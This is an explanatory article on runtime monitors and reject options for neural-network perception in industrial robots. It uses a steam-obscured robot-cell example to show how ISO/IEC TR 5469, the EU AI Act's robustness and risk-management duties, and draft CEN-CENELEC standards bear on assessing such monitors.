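# Runtime uncertainty monitoring in AI robustness and functional-safety standards

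## Runtime monitors, reject options and how products are assessed

A runtime monitor checks, while an AI system is in use, whether the system's current input or output is reliable enough to act on. If it is not, the monitor raises an alarm, withholds the output or triggers a simpler fallback. Engineers study such monitors mainly for perception systems in robots, vehicles and aircraft, because a neural network returns an answer for any input, including inputs that look nothing like its training data. Three standards efforts are relevant to these monitors. ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report on AI and functional safety from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its text also forms the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the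 robustness of neural networks. CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 is the European committee that drafts standards to support the EU's AI Act.

A robot arm that packs trays in a food factory might rely on an overhead camera and a neural network to detect people in its cell. The controller stops the arm when the network detects someone. The developers trained the network on images from dry factory halls. One day, steam from hot-water cleaning on the neighbouring line drifts into view, and a worker walks into the cell behind the steam. The network outputs "empty" with a high confidence score, and the arm keeps moving.

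*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory deployment in which a neural network uses three-dimensional sensor data to estimate how much of each of two zones around a workstation is occupied. The robot stops if occupancy exceeds 0.1% in the inner zone, and slows to 70% of its nominal speed if it exceeds 0.1% only in the outer zone. Both responses occurred repeatedly as workers came to load and unload material. The paper presents the system as a research prototype and leaves certification for later. It calls the network, which detects people, a "safety monitor", but a runtime monitor in the stricter sense checks the neural network itself.

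Suppose the engineers in the food factory add a monitor of the stricter kind, which compares each camera image with a statistical summary of the training images. The steamy image scores far outside the usual range and sets off an alarm. It is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning one unlike the data the developers used to train and test the model. The alarm triggers the fallback, which is whatever takes over after an alarm or a rejection. A fallback can be a simpler controller, a stop, or a person. Here it is a relay that cuts the power and applies the brakes. The arm at rest is the safe state, meaning the equipment is in a condition where the hazard is under control.

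Whether the steam is the network's problem depends on the intended domain, the documented range of inputs and conditions for which the provider designed and validated the system. If the manual restricts the cell to dry air, the steam breaks the conditions of use, and a cheap humidity sensor could detect it without any machine learning. If the manual allows a daily wash-down but nobody collected steamy images, the steam is inside the intended domain but missing from the training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) treats violations of the domain as a separate threat and reserves "OOD" for inputs that are inside the domain but outside the training distribution. This usage is narrower than the common one, but it is useful to an assessor because the remedies differ. The provider enforces the limits of use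 in the first case and collects more data in the second.

A reject option is a rule by which the system withholds an output when its confidence is too low. The idea, which also goes by the name of selective prediction, is much older than deep learning. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, cite work on it from 1970 and write the combined model as

$$m(x)=\begin{cases} h(x) & \text{if } r(x,h)>0\\ \varnothing & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

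where $h$ is the predictor, $r$ is a score from the rejector and $\varnothing$ means that no output appears. They separate two grounds for rejection. In novelty rejection the input is too unlike the training examples. In ambiguity rejection the model cannot recover the right answer in that region of inputs, and more data may not help: if a grey sleeve and a grey cabinet look identical at the camera's resolution, another thousand images leave them identical. The design of the rejector limits what it can catch. One that never sees the predictor's output typically serves only for novelty. One that uses the output can also catch ambiguity, but then it depends heavily on the quality of the confidence measure.

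In medical diagnosis, a rejected case can go to a doctor. A robot controller needs an instruction within a fraction of a second, so the reject symbol $\varnothing$ doesn't protect anyone unless an engineer has already decided what the arm should do when the controller receives it.

### Unfamiliar, wrong and uncertain

Familiarity relates the input to the training data, correctness relates the output to the world, and uncertainty is a property of the score that comes with the output. These are separate, so in the steam example, an unfamiliar image does not imply that the network was wrong, and a wrong output does not imply that its confidence should have been low. Four scenes from the robot cell show how the three combine.

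| Scene | Unfamiliar input? | Wrong output? | Uncertain output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin steam; the network still reports the worker, with a high score | Yes | No | No |
| Dense steam hides the worker; the network reports "empty", with a high score | Yes | Yes | No |
| Clear air, a worker half behind the door frame; the network reports a person, with a low score | No | No | Yes |
| Clear air, a worker in grey crouching by a grey cabinet; the network reports "empty", with a high score | No | Yes | No |

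The crouching worker is the most worrying case. The scene resembles the training images, so a monitor for unfamiliar inputs doesn't flag it, and the score is high, so a confidence threshold doesn't either. The output is nevertheless a hazardous error, a wrong output that can lead to harm if nothing intervenes. TR 5469 warns that classifiers often fail silently in this way, with outputs that are incorrect but confident.

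Even a perfect OOD detector would miss some of a classifier's errors. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) simulated a detector that rejects every OOD image and accepts every familiar one, and counted how many of the classifier's errors it would stop across 27 OOD test sets and two network architectures. With images of entirely new classes, on which the classifier cannot be right, the median share of errors stopped was below 93%. The detector did worse with altered images and adversarial attacks (small changes designed to fool the network). The errors it missed were on familiar images that the classifier misread. One of the classifiers got 127 of its own 50,000 training images wrong.

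A model can also be right on unfamiliar inputs. When Guérin and colleagues brightened test images by a factor of two, a classifier that had been right on 94% of the originals was still right on 80%, so a monitor that rejected all the brightened images would have discarded mostly correct answers. They conclude that developers should judge monitors by the errors they catch, which seems right for comparing detectors on labelled data. An assessor still has a reason to care whether an input is familiar, because, according to TR 5469, it is typically not possible to verify a model's behaviour on unseen inputs. A correct answer in thin steam therefore has no test evidence behind it. Guérin and colleagues count rejecting that answer as lost availability, which an assessor may well accept to keep the system within what the provider tested.

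Low confidence is also an unreliable sign that an input is unfamiliar. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model trained only to tell cars from trucks, which may confidently label a dog a truck because the dog happens to share the features that separate trucks from cars. They tested confidence-based detectors on 14 image models, with the threshold set so that 95% of familiar images passed. On average, more than 60% of out-of-distribution images also passed. Ordinary photographs from the training distribution scored as uncertain when they showed several objects.

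Collecting more training data does not reliably improve a monitor. Some monitors flag an input when several plausible versions of a model disagree about it. Li and colleagues found that this disagreement becomes less useful for detecting unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), inputs as the familiar training data grows, because the plausible versions converge. A provider who reports that a monitor "detects OOD inputs" has not reported how many hazardous errors it misses.

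### Functional safety

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective functions working correctly. The IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005) introduces the field's basic standard, IEC 61508, and illustrates functional safety with an electric motor. A sensor that switches the motor off before it overheats is an example of functional safety, but insulation that withstands the heat is not, although it protects against the same hazard. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a safety function achieves or maintains a safe state for a specific hazardous event.

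The IEC then works through the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. A hazard analysis might show that the brake must act before the cover has risen more than 5 mm, and that the blade must stop within one second. These requirements describe the safety function. A separate risk assessment determines how certain the engineers must be that the function will work. This depends on whether an accident would bruise a hand or amputate it, and on whether operators lift the cover many times a day or less than once a month. The degree of certainty is called safety integrity, and it applies to the whole chain of equipment. In the robot cell, the chain runs from the camera through the network and its monitor to the relay and the brakes, so even an excellent monitor adds little safety if the brakes are worn.

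IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 1 is the lowest. A higher level requires a lower likelihood of dangerous failure and more rigorous engineering. The standard attaches numerical bands to the levels, but failure rates are only part of safety integrity, because equipment fails in two different ways.

A relay contact that welds shut after years of switching is a random hardware failure. It comes from wear, and although nobody can predict when it will happen, engineers can estimate the rate from large numbers of similar relays. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause such as a specification mistake, and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or documentation can eliminate it. The ILO Encyclopaedia lists particular combinations of inputs and environmental conditions among the things that expose such mistakes.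 The steam closely fits this description. Every copy of the network will tend to misread the same steamy scene in the same way, so a second camera running the same network protects against a cracked lens but does little to protect against steam.

*Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) defines a fault as an abnormal condition that may reduce a unit's ability to do its job, an error as a discrepancy between a computed value and the true one, and a failure as the loss of the required function. In the food factory, the fault is the gap in the training data, the error is the output "empty" when a person is present, and the failure is that the arm does not stop. A runtime monitor is meant to prevent the error from leading to a failure, but it does not remove the fault.

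Traditional software had already shifted safety engineers' attention from random to systematic failures. Machine learning makes this shift harder to manage because the function's behaviour comes more from data than from a specification, and there may be no written requirement about steam, for example, to check the network against. According to TR 5469, mature functional-safety standards do not yet cover the use of AI, and some explicitly forbid it.

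### Which documents bind whom

ISO international standards and technical specifications can contain requirements, marked by "shall", and recommendations, marked by "should". ISO uses technical specifications when work is still developing or experts cannot yet agree on a full standard. Technical reports collect survey data, experimental results or accounts of the state of the art, and in ISO's words they "inform rather than specify requirements". TR 5469 is a technical report, so a provider cannot properly claim that a product complies with it.

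ISO/IEC is developing a technical specification on functional safety for AI, TS 22440. It registered the project in May 2024, and the first part is titled "Requirements". The comment period on the committee draft of the third part, a set of application examples, closed on 11 April 2026.

An assessor should not present a suggestion, or a request of their own, as a requirement. The remark in TR 5469 that confidence scores need careful calibration is sensible, but it is a suggestion. A request to see test images with steam in them can also be reasonable, though it may not appear in any text.

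An international standard is binding only if a contract or law makes it so. In the EU, the link between standards and law is usually the harmonised standard, which the European Commission describes as a European standard developed at its request by CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, the three recognised standards organisations. Once the standard's reference is published in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows it gains a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume the product meets the legal requirements the standard aims to cover. CENELEC's *Drafting EN IEC standards for citation in the OJEU* quotes the legal definition, which depends on the Commission's request and not on publication in the Official Journal, so a harmonised standard can exist for a time without giving this presumption.

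Harmonised standards are voluntary, and a provider may demonstrate compliance by another technical route. KAN's *Presumption of conformity* cautions that publication of a standard's reference does not guarantee that the standard covers every necessary aspect. If a robustness standard did not cover monitors, the provider would presumably have to argue that part of the case without its support. Standards have also been delayed, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, names their late preparation as one reason why compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

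### Who does the assessing

Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows whether a product meets its legal requirements, which under the AI Act include Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers assess their own systems by "internal control" in seven of the eight areas of high-risk use listed in the Act's Annex III. In the eighth, biometrics, a provider who has fully applied harmonised standards may choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that an EU member state has designated for the task. A provider who has applied the standards only in part must use a notified body, so these voluntary standards have some practical weight.

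For AI in products already covered by certain EU product-safety laws, the provider instead follows the product law's assessment procedure, which also takes in the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The amended text, in force since 27 July 2026 and reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), keeps this arrangement and adds an assessment of the provider's quality management system. Whether an outsider examines a particular robot cell therefore depends on which law covers it and what procedure that law prescribes.

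Self-assessment relies heavily on the provider's evidence, because no outside assessor asks what the monitor misses. The file for the food-factory robot might contain a sentence such as "a runtime monitor detects unfamiliar images and stops the arm, so the remaining risk is acceptable". That could be true, but it omits which images the provider tested, how many hazardous errors the monitor failed to detect, and whether the arm stopped before anyone could reach it. What evidence should a provider show to support such a claim?

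## Which European duties and draft standards apply to a monitor

The AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be robust but leaves the provider to choose how, so it does not require a runtime monitor. But a provider who relies on a monitor to keep a risk acceptable has to test and document it like any other safety measure, and most of what an assessor can demand follows from that duty.

The most relevant duty is in Article 15(4), which AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, quotes in its guide to robustness. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and the provider must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. The next sentence changes from "shall" to "may", so providers can choose whether to achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe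 plans. In the food factory, a monitor that stops the arm when the camera image looks unfamiliar would be a fail-safe plan. So would a light curtain, which uses no machine learning and stops the arm when a person breaks one of its infrared beams. A provider could use either of these, or another measure, to meet Article 15(4).

Recital 75 comes closer to describing a monitor, because its examples include mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when anomalies occur or when it operates "outside certain predetermined boundaries". Recitals help courts and authorities interpret a law but create no duties, and this one also uses "may". An assessor can cite it to show that stopping is a recognised way to achieve robustness, but not to fail a provider who chose another way. A humidity limit in the manual is a predetermined boundary, but "unlike the training images" becomes one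 only when the provider has fixed a way to score images and a threshold at which the arm stops.

The Act's requirements are firmer for deliberate attacks. Under Article 15(5), the technical solutions must include, where appropriate, measures to detect and respond to attacks, including inputs designed to make the model fail. A monitor that detects manipulated images therefore has a stronger legal basis than one that detects steam. Whether such measures are "appropriate" is still open to argument, since a camera in a locked factory cell is much harder to attack than one at a railway station.

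### What an assessor can ask to see

Providers usually document a monitor under Article 9, on risk management. The provider must identify the foreseeable risks, reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The article mentions safer design, measures to control the risk that remains after design, and information for the deployer, the Act's term for the organisation that uses the system. A monitor is a control measure, so an assessor can ask which hazard it addresses and why the provider did not remove that hazard through design, for example by putting a screen between the robot cell and the hot-water hoses.

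Article 9 also requires tests before the system goes on the market, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds the provider has already defined. Suppose the provider of the food-factory robot tests the monitor on 200 steamy images, each with a hidden worker, and the monitor misses 14, or 7%. The monitor has failed if the file contains a 5% limit dated before the test. Without a limit, the provider could decide after seeing the result that 7% is good enough, which the rule prevents. The article does not name the miss rate as a metric, but no other metric seems adequate where the safety argument depends on the monitor.

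Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the levels of accuracy and robustness that the provider has tested and the deployer can expect, along with any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. Steam would be one such circumstance. A reject option makes the accuracy figure ambiguous. If a system answers 900 of 1,000 images and gets 891 right, its accuracy is 99% on the images it answered but 89.1% on all the images it received. The Act does not specify which figure to report, so an assessor could reasonably ask for both.

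Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to detect anomalies and unexpected performance, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. An alarm from a monitor can help them do so, but the article does not require the system to raise one. In the robot cell, a person with a stop button would probably react too late.

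Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include the test procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, the metrics, and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. The provider must also explain why the performance metrics suit the particular system. An assessor can therefore challenge a file that reports only how well the monitor separates two public image collections when the hazard is a worker in steam. A provider that has not applied harmonised standards must describe in detail the solutions it adopted instead. For now, this applies to every monitor because no harmonised standard for robustness exists.

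### When the duties start and who checks them

All of this applies only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if Annex III lists its use, or if it is a safety component of a product that needs outside assessment under a product law listed in Annex I. The European Union's amending Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of July 2026 postponed the duties by 16 months for Annex III uses, to 2 December 2027, and by 12 months for Annex I products, to 2 August 2028. Until the relevant date, a provider who shows an assessor test results for a monitor does so voluntarily, or because a contract or another law requires it.

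The same regulation amended the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230. An assessor of a robot cell must therefore first determine how far the AI Act's requirements apply to the machine directly and how far they apply through machinery law.

For most Annex III uses, the provider follows the internal control procedure in Annex VI. For example, the provider of a neural network that acts as a safety component in a town's water supply checks its own quality management system, examines its own technical documentation, and verifies that the design process matches that documentation. No outside party needs to examine the monitor before the sale, although an authority can ask for the documentation later.

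Under Annex VII, a notified body may have access to the training and test data, and it can require more evidence or more tests. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. As a last resort, it can obtain access to the trained model. A notified body that doubted a claimed miss rate could therefore test the monitor on new steamy images, whereas under internal control the claim would rest on the provider's own images.

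The lack of a robustness standard has its clearest legal effect on biometric systems. For example, a stadium's face-recognition system might have a reject option, returning no match when the image is too blurred. If the provider could apply harmonised standards in full, Article 43 would let it choose internal control. If no such standards exist, and the Commission has not adopted common specifications (its own technical rules to fill the gap), the provider must use a notified body. The market surveillance authority acts as the notified body if police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system. The article does not explicitly cover cases where standards exist for some requirements but not others. The safer reading is that one missing standard is enough to require a notified body, because the provider has to show compliance with all the requirements.

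The AI Act as adopted in 2024 attached a similar condition to products. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. Under the Act, it could do so only if it had also applied standards or common specifications for all of the high-risk requirements.

### The missing robustness standard

The European Commission's *Draft Standardisation Request* (2022) already listed robustness among the areas that needed European standards. According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission issued the request in May 2023 and has since amended it. The request has separate items for accuracy and robustness. StandICT.eu's call for experts, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, shows that JTC 21 first planned to cover both in a single "AI trustworthiness framework", along with logging, transparency and human oversight.

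The committee then divided the framework into parts, and their numbering has since changed, which can mislead an assessor. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard, and "EN" a finished one. In May 2025 the German standards institute DIN registered part 2, prEN 18229-2, as the part on accuracy and robustness, in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. By July 2026 Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg status list, listed part 1 as logging, part 2 as transparency and part 3 as human oversight, with no part for accuracy or robustness. On 4 August 2026 DIN registered part 4 on accuracy and part 5 on robustness as new projects.

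Later that month, DIN's entry for part 5 listed only a start date, a work-item number and the responsible working group. No draft text appears to be public, so people outside the committee cannot tell whether part 5 will mention runtime monitors or what it will require of them.

Several documents still use the old numbering. DIN's later entry for part 2 has "Accuracy and robustness" in its title but transparency in its abstract. Serbia's standards body, ISS, also keeps the old title in its *AI trustworthiness framework*, and AESIA's guide presents prEN 18229-2 as the future basis for assessing robustness. A provider whose file cites "prEN 18229-2" in support of a monitor may mean an accuracy and robustness text that the committee has since moved elsewhere, so the assessor should ask for the version's title and date.

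The table gives the latest known stage of the documents most relevant to a monitor.

| Document | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management | Published |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | German public enquiry ended November 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | No draft listed in November 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Sent to enquiry May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | DIN lists a draft dated January 2027 |
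| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | In development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Registered August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Registered August 2026, no draft listed |

EN 18286 gives a rough idea of how long part 5 might take. Its public enquiry opened on 30 October 2025, and it was on Luxembourg's list of published standards by the following July, eight or nine months later. At the same pace, part 5 would have to enter enquiry by about March 2027 to be published before the Annex III duties start in December 2027. The Commission would still have to cite it in the Official Journal before anyone gained a presumption of conformity. The committee has missed earlier targets, but it could move faster this time because it agreed in late 2025 to strict time limits on resolving comments, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

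Outsiders have limited access to this work. According to ETUC, stakeholders from any member country can comment on a draft during a public enquiry without belonging to their national standards body. But reading the draft can cost money. DIN sells the German and English version of the risk-management draft from €173.40 (*AI Risk Management*, 2026). Before the enquiry, outsiders may have nothing to read, as is now the case with part 5, but they can follow the committee's delivery calendar in ETUC's newsletter.

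### What the neighbouring standards ask for

EN 18286, on quality management, is the furthest advanced. CEN members' approval vote closed on 11 June 2026. At that point CEN's catalogue entry, *EN 18286* (2026), still marked the standard "Not Harmonized" under the AI Act, so an assessor should check the Official Journal before accepting any presumption of conformity based on it. That presumption would cover the provider's quality management system under Article 17, not the product's robustness under Article 15. Certification to the international management standard ISO/IEC 42001 is not a substitute. Smith reports that the EU's AI Office found that standard not fully aligned with the Act, so it is not among the standards meant to give a presumption.

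The enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), nevertheless contains the most useful requirements so far for someone assessing a monitor, though the wording may have changed before publication. It lets a provider meet the Act's requirements with its own technical solution. Its example, which is close to the robot cell, is a company that makes AI fall detectors and relies on an internal method based on an in-depth risk assessment. A provider who takes this route must record which legal requirements the harmonised standards do not fully cover, then justify its own measures with objective evidence that each requirement is met. Stating that the system uses a state-of-the-art OOD detector would not be enough.

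The draft also requires the provider to write unambiguous, verifiable requirements for the AI system, including requirements for the risk controls. "The monitor detects unfamiliar images" is neither unambiguous nor verifiable, because it doesn't specify how unfamiliar the images are or how often the monitor must succeed. A tester can check "The monitor stops the arm on at least 95% of the images in steam set B, within 200 milliseconds." The draft sets no numerical limits itself, but test plans must contain them or other verifiable criteria for accepting a result. The plans must also describe the test conditions well enough for someone else to reproduce them.

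Validation must be complete before the product goes on the market, and the draft extends this requirement to modifications too small to count as "substantial" under the Act. If an engineer lowers the alarm threshold because the arm stops too often, for example, that change must be validated. A provider that buys the monitor from another company must define how it will check that the monitor meets its requirements, and it remains responsible for the result.

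In the draft, "post-market monitoring" means collecting and reviewing experience with a product after its sale. It is separate from runtime monitoring, and a provider can have either without the other. But post-market monitoring must track how effective the risk controls are, so if a runtime monitor is one of those controls, the provider needs some indicator of how it performs in the field.

The risk-management draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), has clauses on testing, on verifying risk controls and on evaluating the remaining risk. According to its scope, it requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels, so it probably won't give assessors a maximum miss rate. Greece held its enquiry on the draft from 7 May to 30 June 2026, according to ELOT's *AI Risk Management* (2026), and Germany's ran from 11 September to 11 November.

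The draft also ranks risk controls. According to VDE, the German electrotechnical association, inherently safe design comes first, then protective measures, then information and training for users. VDE considers that Article 9 itself sets no such priority, but the article mentions the three in the same order, so the difference may be small in practice. A monitor is a protective measure, so a provider who follows the draft would have to consider design changes before relying on one, and could not replace a feasible monitor with a warning in the manual.

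The draft on conformity assessment, prEN 18285, will cover the procedures for internal control and for assessment by a notified body, according to DIN's *AI Conformity assessment framework*. JTC 21 has been working on it since October 2024. Its scope suggests that it will cover how providers should organise an assessment and leave the technical content to the other standards. The logging draft, CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, may matter for records of alarms. The committee has also adopted the first part of the ISO/IEC 24029 series unchanged, as CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1:2023* (2023), but only as a technical report.

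### The Spanish guide

AESIA's guide is one of the few official texts that deal directly with a system's ability to detect situations it cannot handle reliably. The agency produced it for Spain's regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies test their compliance with the Act under supervision, and revised it on 10 December 2025. The guide is not legally binding, and AESIA offers it as practical help until harmonised standards are available.

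Its opening paragraph states that a high-risk system must be able to detect when it is operating outside the domain set by its intended purpose. This goes beyond the Act, since Article 15 contains no such statement and recital 75 mentions interrupting operation outside set boundaries only as an example. An assessor can cite the passage to justify asking about domain detection. But the guide sets no rules, so a provider does not breach it by having no such detector and explaining how it controls the risk instead.

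The guide is more specific about alarms. When robustness is compromised, the system should alert the people responsible and shut down automatically if they do not respond within a time the provider has established as safe. That suits a system that ranks job applications, where an hour's delay may do little harm. In the robot cell, a worker can reach the arm in a second or two, so the safe waiting time is close to zero and the stop has to come before the alert. The guide's documentation section calls for providers to state minimum acceptable values for their robustness metrics and to provide a way to notify a human operator or interrupt the system when it cannot guarantee those values.

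Its chapter on redundancy and backup is less relevant than the title suggests, because it deals mainly with copying data, restoring systems and spreading servers across several locations. It calls only briefly for "safe failure" mechanisms. In the worked example, a system that screens police reports for false complaints keeps running when one data centre fails. These measures keep a service available but, like a second camera running the same network, do little about steam. Redundancy for a monitor would need a source of information that does not fail in the same way, such as a radar sensor beside the camera.

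Annex II of the guide, on uncertainty, distinguishes randomness in the data from uncertainty due to having too little data. It recommends calibration, which adjusts a model's scores so that, for example, outputs with a score of 0.9 are right about 90% of the time. It also mentions accuracy-rejection curves. To draw one, the tester withholds the least confident outputs, first 1%, then 2%, and so on, and plots the accuracy of the rest. A steep rise shows that many of the errors had low confidence scores. The high-scoring error on the crouching worker in grey would be withheld only very late, and a single average over thousands of easy images could hide it completely.

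The annex sets no target for any of these measures. The guide says little about how quickly a fallback has to act, possibly because both of its running examples, the police reports and an employee-promotion system, involve decisions about people, not moving machinery.

### How specific should a general standard be?

JTC 21 is writing its framework for all sectors. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the accuracy part as "not specific to any particular sector", and the robustness part will presumably be the same.

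Critics object that robustness can be assessed only after a tester decides which aspect of performance should stay stable, which disturbances the system must withstand, and where it will operate. Steam and grey overalls matter for a camera that protects workers but not for software that screens job applications. A standard that covers both can require providers to choose relevant disturbances, but it cannot list ones as specific as steam. In its request, the Commission recognised that providers need at least a range of technical options to suit the system's purpose, but the critics think the planned standards do not yet offer one. They propose a general standard for shared principles and terms, with more specific standards below it for particular domains.

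The Act's wording makes the problem worse because "as resilient as possible" sets no level. Read literally, it would oblige a provider to keep improving a monitor for as long as improvement was possible. It could also favour a monitor that stops the arm for every slightly odd image, which is more resilient in one sense but useless in practice. Article 8 limits the duty by taking into account the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The draft of prEN 18228 defines the state of the art as what is currently and generally accepted as good practice, which need not include experimental research. Under that definition, an assessor could not reject a monitor merely because a recent paper reports a better one. But it is unclear what practice is generally accepted for detecting unfamiliar images, since researchers still disagree about what such detectors should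 measure.

There is still a good case for general requirements, because detailed technical rules go out of date quickly. A standard that had prescribed confidence thresholds for detecting unfamiliar images would have locked in a method that did badly in the tests by Li and colleagues. Separate standards for every sector would also take longer to write, and JTC 21 has not produced even one on robustness. A company that sells the same vision system to factories and hospitals would have to follow several standards. Functional safety has long combined the two approaches, with IEC 61508 as the general standard and more specific ones for particular industries.

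A general standard could cover much of what an assessor needs to evaluate a monitor. It could require providers in any sector to name the hazardous errors that the monitor should catch, fix an acceptable miss rate before testing, report the number of test cases, and show that the fallback acts in time. Listing the disturbances and choosing the acceptable miss rate require sector knowledge, such as that the neighbouring line uses hot water and how badly a miss could injure a worker. Until a sector standard supplies that knowledge, the provider sets the acceptable miss rate, and an assessor who thinks it too lax has to base the objection on the hazard.

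## Classifying the monitor and checking the architecture with ISO/IEC TR 5469

After establishing which duties apply, an assessor determines what the monitor does in the system and how much depends on it. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, helps because it classifies AI components by their role and describes three architectures that can keep equipment safe when an AI component fails. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) is the German adoption. TR 5469 is a technical report and sets no requirements, so a provider cannot breach it.

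Much of ISO/IEC TR 5469 is written in the present tense, and sentences such as "Four points are considered for the development of monitors" are easy to mistake for requirements. An assessor can cite such a sentence to explain why a question is reasonable, but not to record a nonconformity.

### Usage levels and technology classes

Clause 6 gives an example of a classification scheme with two axes. One axis is the usage level, which describes the AI's role in relation to the safety function.

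| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example from a robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and able to make automated decisions about its function | A network that decides whether the arm may move |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but unable to make such decisions | A learned diagnostic |
| B1 | A development tool only; the resulting function can make automated decisions | A tool that generates the stopping logic |
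| B2 | A development tool only; the resulting function cannot make automated decisions | A tool that helps to design a status display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A path planner that changes how often people trip a light curtain |
| D | Outside the safety function and segregated from it, with no effect | Tray-counting software on a separate computer |

The technology class describes how far existing functional-safety methods apply to the component. Developers can build and review a Class I component with existing standards. Those standards only partly cover a Class II component, but developers can identify additional methods that cover the rest. For Class III, no suitable methods were known in 2024.

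Clause 10.2.5 nevertheless mentions statistical evidence as part of justifying Class III technologies, which is hard to reconcile with that definition. If a provider uses such evidence to justify a Class III monitor, the assessor should ask which method the statistics are part of. If that method is adequate, the monitor is arguably Class II; otherwise, the statistics are not enough to justify the monitor.

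One component can contain elements of several classes. The C++ libraries that run a neural network may be Class I while the trained model is Class II or III, so a provider who calls a monitor "Class I" because it runs on a certified library has classified the library rather than the model. TR 5469 does allow a learned monitor to be Class I if engineers can analyse and verify its learned parameters. A monitor that has learned only the normal range of an image's brightness, contrast and sharpness has six parameters to check, the upper and lower limits of each range, whereas a deep network may have millions. However, the simpler monitor may also miss more.

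A footnote to the scheme restricts levels A1 to C to AI that learns only during development. This excludes a monitor that keeps updating its model of a normal image while the robot is in use. In the food factory, such a monitor would cause fewer stops, but the steam returns every day, and after a few weeks the monitor could classify steamy images as normal and let the arm run.

### Three arrangements in the robot cell

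The classification is easiest to apply by asking which component the stop depends on.

| Arrangement | Usage level of the AI | What the assessor mainly checks |
|---|---|---|
| Neural detector with a conventional monitor | Detector A1; the monitor is not AI | Whether the monitor's simple checks catch the hazardous errors |
| Neural detector with a learned monitor | Detector A1; monitor A2, or A1 if safety depends on it | How much of the risk reduction comes from the monitor |
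| AI controller behind a conventional safety function | Controller C or D | Whether the controller can disturb the safety function |

The detector is at level A1 because its output decides whether the arm may move. Annex B of TR 5469 gives the same level to a similar system, a warehouse robot that uses a neural network to estimate depth from camera images and makes a protective stop if something is too close. A conventional monitor, such as code that compares image sharpness with a fixed limit, has no usage level because it contains no AI. Existing software standards apply to it. Compliance with them can show that the code measures sharpness correctly, but not that a loss of sharpness is a good sign of steam.

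A learned monitor is harder to classify. It checks whether the detector's output is reliable but doesn't decide whether a person is in the cell, so it is a diagnostic, the example TR 5469 gives for level A2. An assessor could object that the monitor does make an automated decision, since its alarm stops the arm without anyone's approval. A note in clause 6 partly addresses this objection by allowing the evaluation to change depending on whether the diagnostic is critical to functional safety or only a minor contributor, but it doesn't specify the new level.

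Suppose the manual restricts the cell to dry air and a humidity sensor enforces the limit. The learned monitor then adds protection against unexpected conditions, and A2 is a fair classification. Level C may even fit, because it covers AI that clearly reduces risk further and whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. Now suppose the manual allows the daily wash-down, and the risk is acceptable only because the monitor stops the arm when steam hides a worker. If the monitor fails to stop the arm, it can hit someone, just as it can when the detector wrongly reports "empty". The assessor could reasonably classify this monitor as A1. The automotive example in Annex B supports that classification, since it covers both a camera network and the related monitors and rates the AI technology as A1 and Class II.

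*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a monitor, called FAME, with this kind of critical role. The paper argues that even if a vehicle's AI component fails silently, FAME can detect the failure and trigger the safe state, so the system still meets its safety goals. A provider that made the same argument for a learned monitor could hardly also call that monitor a minor diagnostic.

The classification table gives A1 and A2 the same entries, and for Class II both call for an "appropriate set of requirements". The label can still matter because the developer has to work out that set for each level, so a provider might use an A2 label to justify fewer tests. The assessor can avoid an argument about labels by asking the provider what the remaining risk would be if the monitor never raised an alarm. If the provider says that risk would be unacceptable, the monitor needs evidence as strong as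 the evidence for any other part of the safety function.

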